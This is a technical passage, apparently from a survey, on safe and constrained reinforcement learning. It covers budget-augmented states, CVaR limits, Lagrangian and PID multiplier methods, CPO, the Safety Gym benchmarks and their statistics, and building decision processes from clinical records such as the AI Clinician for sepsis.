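Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, show why with a small problem. At each step, an agent either continues and earns 1, or stops for good and earns 0. Its discounted return must not exceed 1. If the limit applies only on average, the best policy that ignores the past continues with probability 1/(1 + γ) at every step. With γ = 0.9, 47% of runs earn nothing, 25% earn exactly 1, and 28% exceed the limit. Continuing once and then stopping would earn exactly 1 every time, but the agent must remember what it has earned to do this.

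Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this memory to the state. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) The extra variable z starts at the budget d and changes after each step to

z′ = (z − c) / γ_c

where c is the cost of the step and γ_c the discount factor for cost. While z is at least 0, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once z is negative, it receives a penalty −n instead. Costs are never negative, so an agent that has overspent cannot recover.

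With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with finite expected return stays within the budget with probability one and has the highest expected return of all policies that do. This requirement is stricter than any limit on CVaR with α above zero. In practice the penalty n has to be finite, and the optimal values approach those of the strict problem as n grows. Bellman's equation holds in the enlarged problem, so any standard algorithm can solve it.

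On a simulated pendulum, all test runs of the three modified algorithms stayed within budget, while the methods that cap average cost had some runs over it. Sootla and colleagues describe this as safety with probability one, but they tested five trained policies on 100 runs each, and 500 runs without a violation are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. On harder navigation tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but more appeared at 10,000 and 100,000, probably for numerical reasons.

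Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that the penalty is the same however far the agent exceeds its budget. An agent far over budget gains nothing by reducing the excess, so it has little to learn from. The method also combines reward and penalty in a single value estimate, which becomes invalid if the designer changes the penalty.

Their own method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), keeps the remaining budget in the state but learns separate distributions for reward and cost. It penalises only the expected excess over the budget b, E[max(0, C − b)], with a multiplier that it adjusts during training. A run with a cost of 60 therefore adds more to the penalty than one with a cost of 30, and runs under budget cannot offset either. The penalised quantity is the expectation in the CVaR formula with ν fixed at b. Training uses budgets drawn at random between 0 and 30, so that the designer can choose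 one afterwards.

They evaluated UCP on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with a standard cost budget of 25 per run. In one of them, a car has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards:

| Method | Average return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| UCP with an average cap | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
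| UCP trained for one budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average cap, no budget in the state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

In the first two rows, the limit on excess cost cut the share of runs over budget to about a quarter and reduced return by only 2%. Including the budget in the state was not enough by itself, since the second method did that too. Across 16 navigation tasks, UCP had a higher return than every baseline, including Sauté RL, and kept its average cost within the limit.

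A version of UCP with a separate budget for each kind of cost also handled a case that Sootla and colleagues had left open. On a harder car task, it earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while ordinary UCP earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2.

These results are good, but they do not guarantee that a run will stay within the budget. Taken literally, the constraint requires the expected excess to be zero, which would rule out every violation. The algorithm allows a small tolerance because reaching zero may be impossible, and nearly one run in ten still exceeded the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires name the lack of theoretical analysis as a key limitation.

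### When the tail will not shrink

Tetteh and Fleming had much less success on similar tasks. They tested five standard algorithms for capping average cost on three navigation tasks, and the worst tenth of runs had costs 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. They then tried stronger methods on two of these tasks, including adding the budget to the state, adjusting the multiplier based on tail costs, and using cost quantiles. As they tightened the constraints, return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of runs stayed above about 130.

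The results were quite different on four locomotion tasks, where the cost is the number of steps on which a robot moves too fast. The quantile method, OQ-SAC, kept the worst tenth of outcomes within budget in every training run on three of the four tasks, with good returns. Penalising average cost instead of the tail also worked on the two tasks where it was tried.

They suggest that rare bad outcomes can be limited only if runs that are both safe and rewarding occur often. With OQ-SAC, all runs of one simulated runner were safe and returns were high, but on a button-pressing task only 7% of runs were safe, and some of those had high returns. They caution that this is only a pattern in their data, since every success was on a locomotion task and every failure was on a navigation task.

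UCP's results suggest that a robot can limit its worst outcomes in navigation and still earn a high return. The version trained for one budget exceeded a cost of 25 in 0.7% of runs, by 8.3 on average. By the CVaR formula with ν = 25, the average cost of its worst tenth of runs was at most 25 + 0.007 × 8.3 / 0.1 ≈ 25.6. The robot and the training differed from Tetteh and Fleming's, so these results do not contradict their measurements, but they make it more likely that the failures came from the methods Tetteh and Fleming tried than from navigation itself.

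### Few samples in the tail

The rarer the outcomes a limit covers, the less data there is about them. Each of Tetteh and Fleming's main estimates comes from 100 test runs, so the worst 10% is ten runs and the worst 1% would be one. If the courier takes the slow route a hundred times, there is a 37% chance that it never fails, and the estimated CVaR is then 0. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated runs per update in the buyer experiment, which is hardly possible with a real robot.

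About 300 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sampled runs to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, at a stated confidence and without a model of the environment. They then generate states whose safety is still in doubt and train the agent further on those. The bounds assume that the agent will meet the same distribution of runs in use as in training, and they cover only how often violations happen, not how large they are.

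Another approach is to act more cautiously when the estimate is poor. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) train several networks to predict the outcomes of a simulated car's actions at road junctions. The more their predictions of the tail differ, the stricter the car's safety filter becomes. Li and colleagues add the filter because the risk-sensitive policy has no formal guarantee of its own.

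Feng (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, traces many violations of ordinary cost limits to updates that maximize reward close to the limit, where small estimation errors matter most. More cautious updates near the limit reduced violations by up to 99% compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance. The same change should help with tail limits, where estimation errors are larger. None of these methods can be used to identify a kind of accident that never occurred in the data.

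### The choice of risk level

A limit on CVaR requires two numbers, the limit and the share of runs α, and it is often unclear why α should be 5% instead of 1%. The choice can matter a great deal. Take again one scrape in 20 trips (damage 1) and one wreck in 20,000 (damage 1,000):

| Worst share of trips | CVaR with scrapes | CVaR with wrecks |
|---|---|---|
| All trips | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 |
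| 1% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 |
| 0.005% | 1 | 1,000 |

CVaR at the 5% level does not distinguish the two cases any better than the average does, because the worst 5% of trips contains all the damage in both. It singles out the wrecks only when α is close to their actual frequency, where data are scarcest.

Defenders can answer that the designer need not fix the level in advance. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* draws a new α for every training run and gives it to the policy as an input, so that one network learns to behave more or less cautiously depending on α. UCP does the same with budgets. The owner can then see how much reward the policy loses at each level of caution before choosing one. Somebody still has to make that better-informed choice, just as they would have to choose the weight on a penalty or the cap in a CMDP.

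Some measures of risk have no α. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that an expected cost spreads the danger at one moment over the whole run. They measure safety by how quickly the probability of having stayed safe so far falls over time. One controller tries to slow this decline as much as possible, and a second optimises performance. For the courier, slowing the decline as much as possible means always taking the slow route, so the method avoids α only by putting safety ahead of any amount of reward.

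### Plans that change halfway

Another objection is that an agent may follow a plan that, once the run is under way, looks wrong by its own measure of risk. Suppose one morning in ten is foggy, and a foggy trip always causes damage of 30. On clear mornings, a careful route always causes damage of 5, while a quick route causes damage of 20 with probability 0.1 and otherwise none.

Before the owner knows the weather, the worst tenth of trips are the foggy ones, so CVaR at the 10% level is 30 whichever route the courier takes on clear mornings. The quick route is then the better plan because it causes less damage on average. But once the owner knows the morning is clear, the quick route has a CVaR of 20 and the careful route has a CVaR of 5, so the careful route is better by the same measure.

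This makes it hard to plan step by step with Bellman's equation. One proposed remedy changes the risk level during the run. In the example, the level would rise from 10% to 100% in fog, because all foggy trips are in the tail, and fall to zero in clear weather. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives the general rule, in which each transition multiplies the level by a further factor. According to *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a common decomposition of this kind correctly evaluates a fixed policy but can fail to find the best one.

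Including the cost so far in the state works better. For a fixed ν, minimising E[max(0, C − ν)] is then an ordinary problem with a single penalty at the end of the run, and Bellman's equation holds. Chow and colleagues use this for their step-by-step algorithms. With ν = 20 in the example, damage of 20 adds no penalty, so the courier has no reason to abandon the quick route when the morning turns out clear. The method requires a larger state and a search for the right ν.

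The owner may still find it strange to ignore a one-in-ten chance of serious damage because fog would have been worse. The agent could instead apply CVaR again at every step to the remaining risk. The courier then takes the careful route on clear mornings, and its plan never changes halfway. However, over two steps this means looking at the worst tenth of the worst tenth, so the agent becomes more cautious as runs get longer. The limit also no longer corresponds to a share of runs that the owner could count.

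## Do trained neural networks keep to their cost limit?

For a small CMDP with a known model, a linear program finds a policy that meets the cost limit exactly. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee this, because it changes the policy in small steps based on noisy estimates of reward and cost. The policy may be over the limit after any step, including the last. Most methods adjust the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together.

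### The primal-dual loop

Each round of training runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimates its expected return J_r and expected cost J_c. It then makes two updates, where θ stands for the network's weights, λ for the multiplier, d for the limit, and η_θ and η_λ for step sizes:

θ ← θ + η_θ · (∇J_r(θ) − λ · ∇J_c(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ · (J_c(θ) − d))

The first (primal) update improves the policy using the current penalty weight on cost. The second (dual) update raises that weight if the policy is over the cost limit and lowers it otherwise. PPO-Lag adds this loop to PPO, while SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag add it to SAC and TD3, which can reuse old data.

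The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it reacts late. Suppose the courier adjusts its share of fast trips directly, with η_θ = 0.02 and η_λ = 500. (The second step size has to be large because failure rates are small numbers.) It starts with the right mixture but with λ = 0:

| Update | Multiplier λ | Share of fast trips | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.050 |
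| 6 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 114 | 0.36 | 0.043 |
| 16 | 67 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.055 |

While the penalty λ on failures is low, the courier takes the fast route more and more often. By update 6, λ has passed its correct value of 44.4, but the courier's failure rate is still far above the cap, so λ keeps rising. The penalty becomes so high that the courier stops taking the fast route altogether, λ falls back to zero, and the cycle repeats. The failure rate averages 0.046 over the 25 updates, which is within the cap, but 12 of the 25 policies exceed it. A smaller η_λ makes the violations worse because λ takes longer to rise.

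The courier is an extreme case because its reward and cost are both linear in the share of fast trips. In other problems, curvature can damp the swings. But neural networks add another difficulty, which Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) point out in *SGPC*. A network trained mostly on data from policies over the limit may estimate rewards badly once the policy is within the limit. The policy then has poor guidance when it should be learning to earn more reward safely.

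### Faster control of the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the multiplier as a control signal. Engineers often control a heater or a motor with three terms: one proportional to the current error, one to its integral (the accumulated error), and one to its derivative (how fast it is changing). The ordinary dual update has only the integral term. With e for the current excess J_c − d and I for the sum of past excesses, which is kept at or above zero, the PID version is

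λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, rise in J_c since the last update))

The proportional term raises the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the policy exceeds the limit and removes that increase as soon as the policy is back within it. The derivative term responds to rising cost even before the policy reaches the limit. In the courier example, K_I = 500 alone gives the ordinary update. Adding K_P = 2,000 lowers the peak failure rate from 0.082 to 0.066, and by update 20 the rate is within 0.002 of the limit and settling.

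Belouadah and colleagues, in their work on CSPO, adjust the strength of such a correction automatically. The shortest change in the weights that brings the policy back to the limit has a length of roughly the excess divided by the slope of the cost. Where cost changes steeply with the weights, a strong push would overshoot, and where it changes slowly, a weak push would achieve little. CSPO therefore uses the multiplier

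λ + α · max(0, J_c − d) / ‖∇J_c‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess to remove at once. The added term is a proportional one that switches off within the limit, so it does not change which policies solve the original problem.

Liu and colleagues address the falling multiplier more directly. When the cost network predicts that an action would take the policy over the limit, their method tries small random changes to the action and picks one predicted to exceed the limit by less. It then trains the policy towards that safer action, using a second multiplier that grows whenever the method finds such an action and never falls. If the policy later drifts back over the limit, this multiplier is still at its full value and takes effect at once. The method changes only the training, so the agent still takes the actions its policy chooses.

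### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), avoided the running total by solving a small constrained problem at every update. They start from an exact formula for the cost of a new policy π′. The advantage A_c(s, a) = Q_c(s, a) − V_c(s) is the extra cost, in expectation, of taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy π. The formula is

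J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

where the expectation is over the states and actions that π′ visits. The agent has data only from π. CPO therefore averages over the states that π visits instead, and keeps the two policies close enough for this to be a reasonable approximation. It allows an average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities differ, of at most δ. The policies within this distance form the trust region.

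For a small change x in the weights, CPO then replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations. With g for the gradient of reward, b for the gradient of cost and c = J_c(π) − d for the current excess, it solves

maximise g · x subject to c + b · x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The matrix H describes how strongly changes in the weights alter the action probabilities. If a solution exists, it has the form

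x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / m

where ν is the price of cost and m scales the step to fit the trust region. CPO calculates ν afresh each time, so the price does not lag behind the policy. If no step within the trust region can meet the cost condition, CPO ignores the reward and takes the recovery step

x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b

which lowers the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. For the courier, whose cost really is a straight line in the share of fast trips, CPO would increase that share up to 4/9 and stop there.

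Averaging over the old policy's states introduces an error, but Achiam and colleagues could bound it. A policy that differs little in each state also visits similar states. If the constrained problem has a solution, the new policy satisfies

J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the values that Belouadah and colleagues used for CPO, the permitted excess is 1,400ε. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound says nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. It also assumes that CPO solves the problem exactly, whereas in practice CPO uses the straight-line version with gradients estimated from samples.

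Later methods keep the trust region but handle the limit differently. PCPO first takes the best step for reward, then projects the policy back to the limit. C-TRPO changes the measure of distance so that the trust region should contain only policies within the limit. If the current policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO takes a recovery step.

### Safety Gym

The first widely used test of these methods was Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated robot, which can be a simple point, a car or a four-legged walker, has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. Each task has several levels of difficulty, and the layout changes with every episode so the robot can't memorise a safe path. An unsafe step usually adds 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes last 1,000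 steps, so the usual limit of 25 allows the robot to be unsafe for 2.5% of the time.

Ray and colleagues found that the simple Lagrangian methods came close to the cost limit. CPO has stronger theory behind it, but it usually exceeded the limit while earning more reward. They attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors. They also measured the average cost over all of training.

### Results since Safety Gym

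Safety-Gymnasium, the successor, adds tasks in which a robot must run forward without exceeding a speed limit. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine of its tasks, training each for ten million steps with a limit of 25. Three tasks show the range:

| Method | Ant: return | Ant: cost | PointGoal: return | PointGoal: cost | CarButton: return | CarButton: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
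| CSPO | 3,232 | 24.5 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 0.70 | 23.4 |
| PPO-Lag | 3,134 | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 25.8 |
| PPO with PID | 3,190 | 25.3 | 6.4 | 25.1 | −1.36 | 32.7 |
| CPO | 3,056 | 19.6 | 22.6 | 26.9 | 0.85 | 33.3 |
| C-TRPO | 3,043 | 18.0 | 19.3 | 24.8 | 0.65 | 34.8 |

CSPO was within the cost limit on all nine tasks. PPO-Lag exceeded it on four, by less than 2 on three of them and by 5.5 on the fourth, so simple primal-dual training comes reasonably close on most of these tasks. CSPO did not always have the highest return. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it returned 2,008, while PPO with PID control returned 2,798 at a cost of 24.2. Belouadah and colleagues set α to 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks.

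PID control kept the cost near the limit on most tasks, but its return on PointGoal was very low. When Liu and colleagues combined it with SAC, however, it achieved a higher return than the ordinary multiplier. The low return on PointGoal therefore probably comes from the particular implementation or its settings.

Liu and colleagues tested their method, SGPC, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with one to three million training steps. After training, they ran 100 test episodes for each of five runs. These are the average results, with the standard deviation of the cost:

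| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost | PointGoal: reward | PointGoal: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 3,322 | 195.3 ± 389.3 | 20.6 | 21.3 ± 24.4 |
| SAC with PID | 2,521 | 3.0 ± 6.7 | 26.2 | 26.5 ± 24.0 |
| CPO | 1,802 | 30.4 ± 25.7 | 7.1 | 19.4 ± 41.4 |
| SAC with SGPC | 2,658 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 25.6 | 12.6 ± 16.7 |

Both versions of SGPC, one based on SAC and one on TD3, had an average cost below the limit of 25 on all eight tasks. CPO exceeded the limit on six, but the comparison puts CPO at a disadvantage because it cannot reuse old data and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, may need more steps.

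SGPC often finished far below the limit, so an older method with a stricter limit might do about as well. On PointGoal, TD3 with PID control and a limit of 15 roughly matched TD3 with SGPC and a limit of 25, with an average cost of 11.5 and a reward of 24.4, compared with 9.6 and 23.3. On the running tasks, two older methods each did about as well as SGPC on one task but not the other. With a limit of 15, SAC with PID control earned 2,829 on Ant at a cost of 5.4, close to the 2,886 and 7.0 of SAC with SGPC and a limit of 25, but it had an average cost of 32.6 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. CVPO did as well as SGPC on Hopper but earned only 1,721 on Ant. TD3-Lag with a limit of 5 had an average cost of 390 on Hopper, while both versions of SGPC stayed below 0.5 with the same limit.

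Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use no multiplier. They train a network to predict the risk of future violations and calculate two directions for each update, one that raises reward and one that lowers risk. They remove any part of each direction that works against the other, then update the policy along both. They prove that a small enough step both raises reward and lowers risk if the gradients are exact. Sampled gradients are not exact, so the guarantee does not carry over to them.

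At the end of training on PointGoal, CCPO violated the constraint in 4.9% of episodes, compared with 46.5% for PPO-Lag and 50.2% for CPO, and it had the highest return. On a racing-car task, CCPO had a lower violation rate than CPO (4.5% versus 26.1%) but also a lower return (13.9 versus 17.7). These rates do not show whether a method met its cost limit. They also favour CCPO somewhat, because PPO-Lag and CPO constrain the average cost, not the share of episodes with violations.

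In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) try to make early training more stable. They first calculate a target policy that is closer to meeting the constraints, whether or not a network can represent it, and then train the network to imitate that policy. They prove that this kind of process converges to the safe set, and report results comparable or superior to those of highly tuned methods.

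Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests safe reinforcement learning on nine problems from operations research, the planning and scheduling field where constrained MDPs originated. Many of the decisions combine discrete choices with continuous quantities. Existing algorithms did well on some of the tasks and failed on others, so good results on Safety-Gymnasium are weak evidence that an algorithm will work in a factory or a power system.

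### Runs hidden by the average

When a paper reports that a method satisfies its constraint, this usually means that the average cost over several runs was within the limit at the end of training. Some runs may still have ended over the limit, and the policy may have exceeded it during training. A company that trains one robot needs to know about its own run, and if it trains on the real machine, it also needs to know about violations during training.

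On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lag's average cost was 195 with a standard deviation of 389, where the cost is the number of steps, out of 1,000, on which the robot runs too fast. A standard deviation that large is possible only if almost every episode had a cost near 0 or near 1,000, so the average doesn't describe a typical episode. The figures fit four runs that hardly ever broke the speed limit and a fifth that broke it on about 970 steps of every episode. The rewards, 3,322 ± 3,430, fit the same explanation, with about 1,600 for each of the four runs and 10,200 for the fifth, on which the limit seems to have had no effect.

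*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. On a version of HalfCheetah with a cost limit of zero and an adversary disturbing the robot, PPO-Lag had an average cost of 152.9 with a standard deviation of 341.1 over five runs. One run with a cost of about 763 and four with almost none would give these values.

A small spread can also show that every run met the limit. With five runs of equal size, no run's average can be more than two standard deviations above the overall average. SAC with SGPC had a cost of 7.0 ± 8.7 on Ant, so its worst run averaged at most 24.4 in testing. The same calculation confirms that all five runs met the limit on all five running tasks, but it can't show whether they did on the three navigation tasks, where costs vary more between episodes. For each of the older SAC and TD3 methods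 in the comparison, it confirms that all runs met the limit on at most one of the eight tasks.

The best evidence on this question comes from JointSAC, Rao and colleagues' method. It learns one value for safety and another for reward, and stops counting further reward once the estimated return exceeds the estimated safety. In 1,500 test episodes per environment, its average cost was 0.00 ± 0.00 in seven of 11 environments and at most 0.03 in the others. The theory guarantees no violations after convergence only when there are finitely many states and the algorithm keeps a table of values. Rao and colleagues state that the neural network version loses this strict guarantee.

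Belouadah and colleagues report an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but it can exclude a single failed run, so their results cannot show whether trained networks keep to their cost limit.

An average over situations can be just as misleading. Hao and colleagues trained a simulated car to brake before an obstacle and tested it from 15 combinations of distance and speed. CCPO and CPO always stopped in time, while PPO-Lag and two other methods failed from at least one starting point. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained planners in a wargame simulator where losing a crewed aircraft, for example, violates a constraint. One method met its 5% budget on average but committed violations almost four times as often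 as the budget allowed in one of the five scenarios.

### Violations during training

Almost all of these methods exceed the limit during training. Belouadah and colleagues counted the epochs in which the average cost was over the limit, in runs of 500 epochs of 20,000 steps each. Depending on the task, CSPO averaged 13 to 123 such epochs per run, and PPO-Lag 28 to 214. CSPO also returned to the limit sooner, after 2 to 8 epochs on average, compared with 5 to 26 for PPO-Lag. But an epoch contains about 20 episodes, so a recovery of three epochs means about 60 episodes over the limit.

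These counts partly reflect sampling noise. On navigation tasks, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of about 25, so an average over 20 episodes is typically off by 5 or 6. A policy with a true average cost of 24 would appear to exceed a limit of 25 in roughly four epochs out of ten. To stay within the limit consistently in these measurements, a method must keep its true average cost well below it.

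In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require the expected cost to stay within the limit in every training episode. Their agent does not know how the environment behaves, so it samples several models that are plausible given the data so far. It may use only a policy that meets a slightly stricter limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the agent corrects the models that no longer fit, and the set of permitted policies grows.

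Suppose the courier doesn't know the fast route's failure rate but has three models of it, with rates of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.14. To meet the cap of 0.05 in all three, it can take the fast route on at most 31% of trips. If it planned with the average of the models instead, it would allow itself the fast route on 41% of trips, and if the true rate were 0.14, it would fail on 6.4% of all trips.

An agent that only avoids risk may never collect the data it needs to improve. Vignola and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, which requires each policy to visit situations where the models are uncertain enough. When no safe policy can satisfy this requirement, exploration ends.

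They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses in training meets the limit. The proof models the environment with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible functions, and requires three things:

- The random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- The true behaviour differs from the designer's initial model by no more than a known amount.
- At least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every model that the designer considers possible at the start.

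The agent must also draw enough models for one of them to be close to the truth. The number the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but 30 models were enough in the experiments. On two small control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within the cost limit in every episode of all five runs. A version that planned with the average model violated the limit on both tasks.

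For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replace the Gaussian processes with five neural networks, and the proof no longer applies. They tested this version on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around an obstacle. They first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy, about seven minutes of driving at 60 steps per second. The car then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. Its average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and it earned more reward than the initial policy. In simulation, the method also stayed within its limit throughout training on five tasks, with 25 runs each. However, the initial data for the simulated tasks came from a policy that could be unsafe, and they counted violations only after collecting it.

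Bagci and colleagues' planner uses a learned model of risk to restrict which plans it may propose. It had violations in 4% of its 8,000 training missions, the fewest of the methods they compared, and was the only one whose estimated violation rate stayed within 5% in every scenario after training. They point out that a planner which always stands down has no violations, so a count of violations means little without the reward.

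| Method | Within the limit on average at the end | In every run | Throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | On 5 of 9 tasks | No, one run probably failed badly | No |
| CSPO | On 9 of 9 tasks | Unknown | No |
| SAC with SGPC | On 8 of 8 tasks | On the 5 running tasks | Unknown |
| JointSAC (limit of zero) | On 7 of 11 tasks, very close on 4 | On the same 7 tasks | No guarantee |
| Sampled models, Gaussian processes | On 2 small tasks | On both tasks | Yes, with a proof |
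| Sampled models, neural networks | On 5 simulated tasks and a real car | On the 5 simulated tasks | Yes in the tests, without a proof |

Like most safety filters, the method of Vignola and colleagues needs some knowledge of the environment before training starts.

### An experiment to settle the question

Five training runs are too few to show that a method is reliable. Five successes in five runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the method succeeds in more than 55% of runs. Showing with the same confidence that it succeeds in at least 95% of runs takes 59 runs without a failure. Bagci and colleagues calculate the same number for trials of a single plan.

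Each final policy would also need a longer test. With a standard deviation of 25 per episode, 100 episodes leave a margin of error of about 4, which is too wide to tell a cost of 23 from one of 26. Reducing the margin to 1 takes about 1,700 episodes, or 1.7 million steps. That is practical in a simulator, since Belouadah and colleagues used ten million steps to train each policy.

To cover all of training, the experimenter could save 20 copies of the policy along the way and test each in the same manner, without letting the agent learn from the tests. This would take about three and a half times as many steps as training, and making so many comparisons would require a stricter confidence level. The count of violations should begin with the first data collected, including any recorded to build an initial model.

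The experimenter should choose all settings beforehand on other tasks and report results separately for each kind of starting situation. The comparison should include a policy that does nothing and PPO-Lag with an internal limit of perhaps 15 where the real limit is 25. If the stricter PPO-Lag passed all 59 final tests with a similar reward, the newer ways of adjusting the multiplier would be unnecessary for a policy trained in simulation. For training on a real machine, a method would also have to keep every saved copy of the policy within the limit and earn clearly more reward than the policy that does nothing.

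## Building the decision process from data

A linear program needs transition probabilities, a shield needs a list of possible next states, and a primal-dual method needs samples from a simulator or a real machine. A benchmark comes with an environment already written. A hospital or a delivery firm usually has only records of what people did, so the designer has to build the decision process from those records. Any penalty, cap, safe action set or tail limit can then be no better than the estimates it is based on.

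### From records to an MDP

The designer starts by choosing the states. A state should contain everything that affects what happens next, but each added variable multiplies the number of states and leaves fewer records for each. Ten variables with three levels each give 59,049 states. Choosing the actions and the length of a time step involves the same tradeoff between detail and the amount of data available.

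The next step is counting. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the records show action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of those times that led to s′. The estimated transition probability is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

and the estimated reward r̂(s, a) is the average reward recorded for that pair. Costs work the same way. An MDP with these estimates in place of the true quantities is a data-driven MDP, and any method for ordinary MDPs can solve it.

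The designer should check the Markov assumption, because clustering or rounding can hide relevant differences. One test is to split the records for a pair (s, a) by the state that preceded s. If the distribution of next states differs greatly between the groups, the state leaves out relevant information, which the designer should add.

State-action pairs that rarely appear in the data are the hardest to handle. If a pair never occurs, the formula divides zero by zero. If it occurs five times without a failure, the estimated failure rate is zero, but a pair with a true rate of 45% would also show no failures in five tries about one time in twenty. The designer can ban rare pairs, borrow data from similar states, or keep the pairs and plan for a wide range of possible outcomes. A ban is the simplest choice, but it can remove an unusual action that is needed in an emergency.

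### When an average is enough

A CMDP can represent the reward and cost of each state-action pair by their means, because expected totals are sums of the expected values at each step. Two cost distributions with the same mean therefore lead to the same optimal policy.

The designer needs the whole cost distribution to limit its tail, for example with CVaR, or to cap the probability of exceeding a budget. To estimate it, the designer computes, for each state-action pair and every value z, the share of visits on which the cost was at most z. If cost and next state are related, the designer also needs their joint distribution.

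The spread of an action's costs also affects how reliable its estimated mean is. Suppose one action always costs 1, and another costs 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. Both have a mean cost of 1, but after ten visits there is a 90% chance that the second action's estimated mean is still 0.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the right doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built an MDP for this dosing decision from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

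The data covered up to three days per patient in four-hour blocks, with 48 variables including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm grouped the blocks into 750 states of similar patients, and two more states represented death and discharge. Each of the two drugs had five dose levels, including zero, which gave 25 actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. With only two outcomes, the mean determines the whole distribution, so working with averages loses no information.

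They counted transitions in 80% of the admissions and solved the resulting MDP exactly. To check the Markov assumption, they measured how long patients stayed in each state. If the chance of leaving a state does not depend on the time already spent there, these durations follow an exponential decay, as they did for virtually all states. This check does not test whether a patient's next state also depends on earlier states or doses.

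Komorowski and colleagues let the system choose in each state only among doses that doctors had given fairly often in that state, and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times. They describe this as a sensible precaution where a bad policy could cause harm. It is a kind of action mask, but it is based on how often doctors had given a dose, not on whether the dose was safe.

The threshold is also low. The training data contain at most about 246,000 four-hour blocks for 18,750 pairs of state and action, or about 13 per pair on average, and most of these blocks involve the few doses that doctors usually give. Such a threshold should delete doses rather than single outcomes, because if it deleted outcomes, a dose followed by death in four cases out of 200 would look harmless.

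### Evaluating a policy that nobody has used

Komorowski and colleagues could not try the policy on patients, so they estimated its value from the remaining records by weighted importance sampling. Each patient gets a weight

w = product over steps of π_AI(a | s) / π_doctors(a | s)

and the estimate is the weighted average of the patients' returns. Patients whose doctors happened to act as the AI would have count for more.

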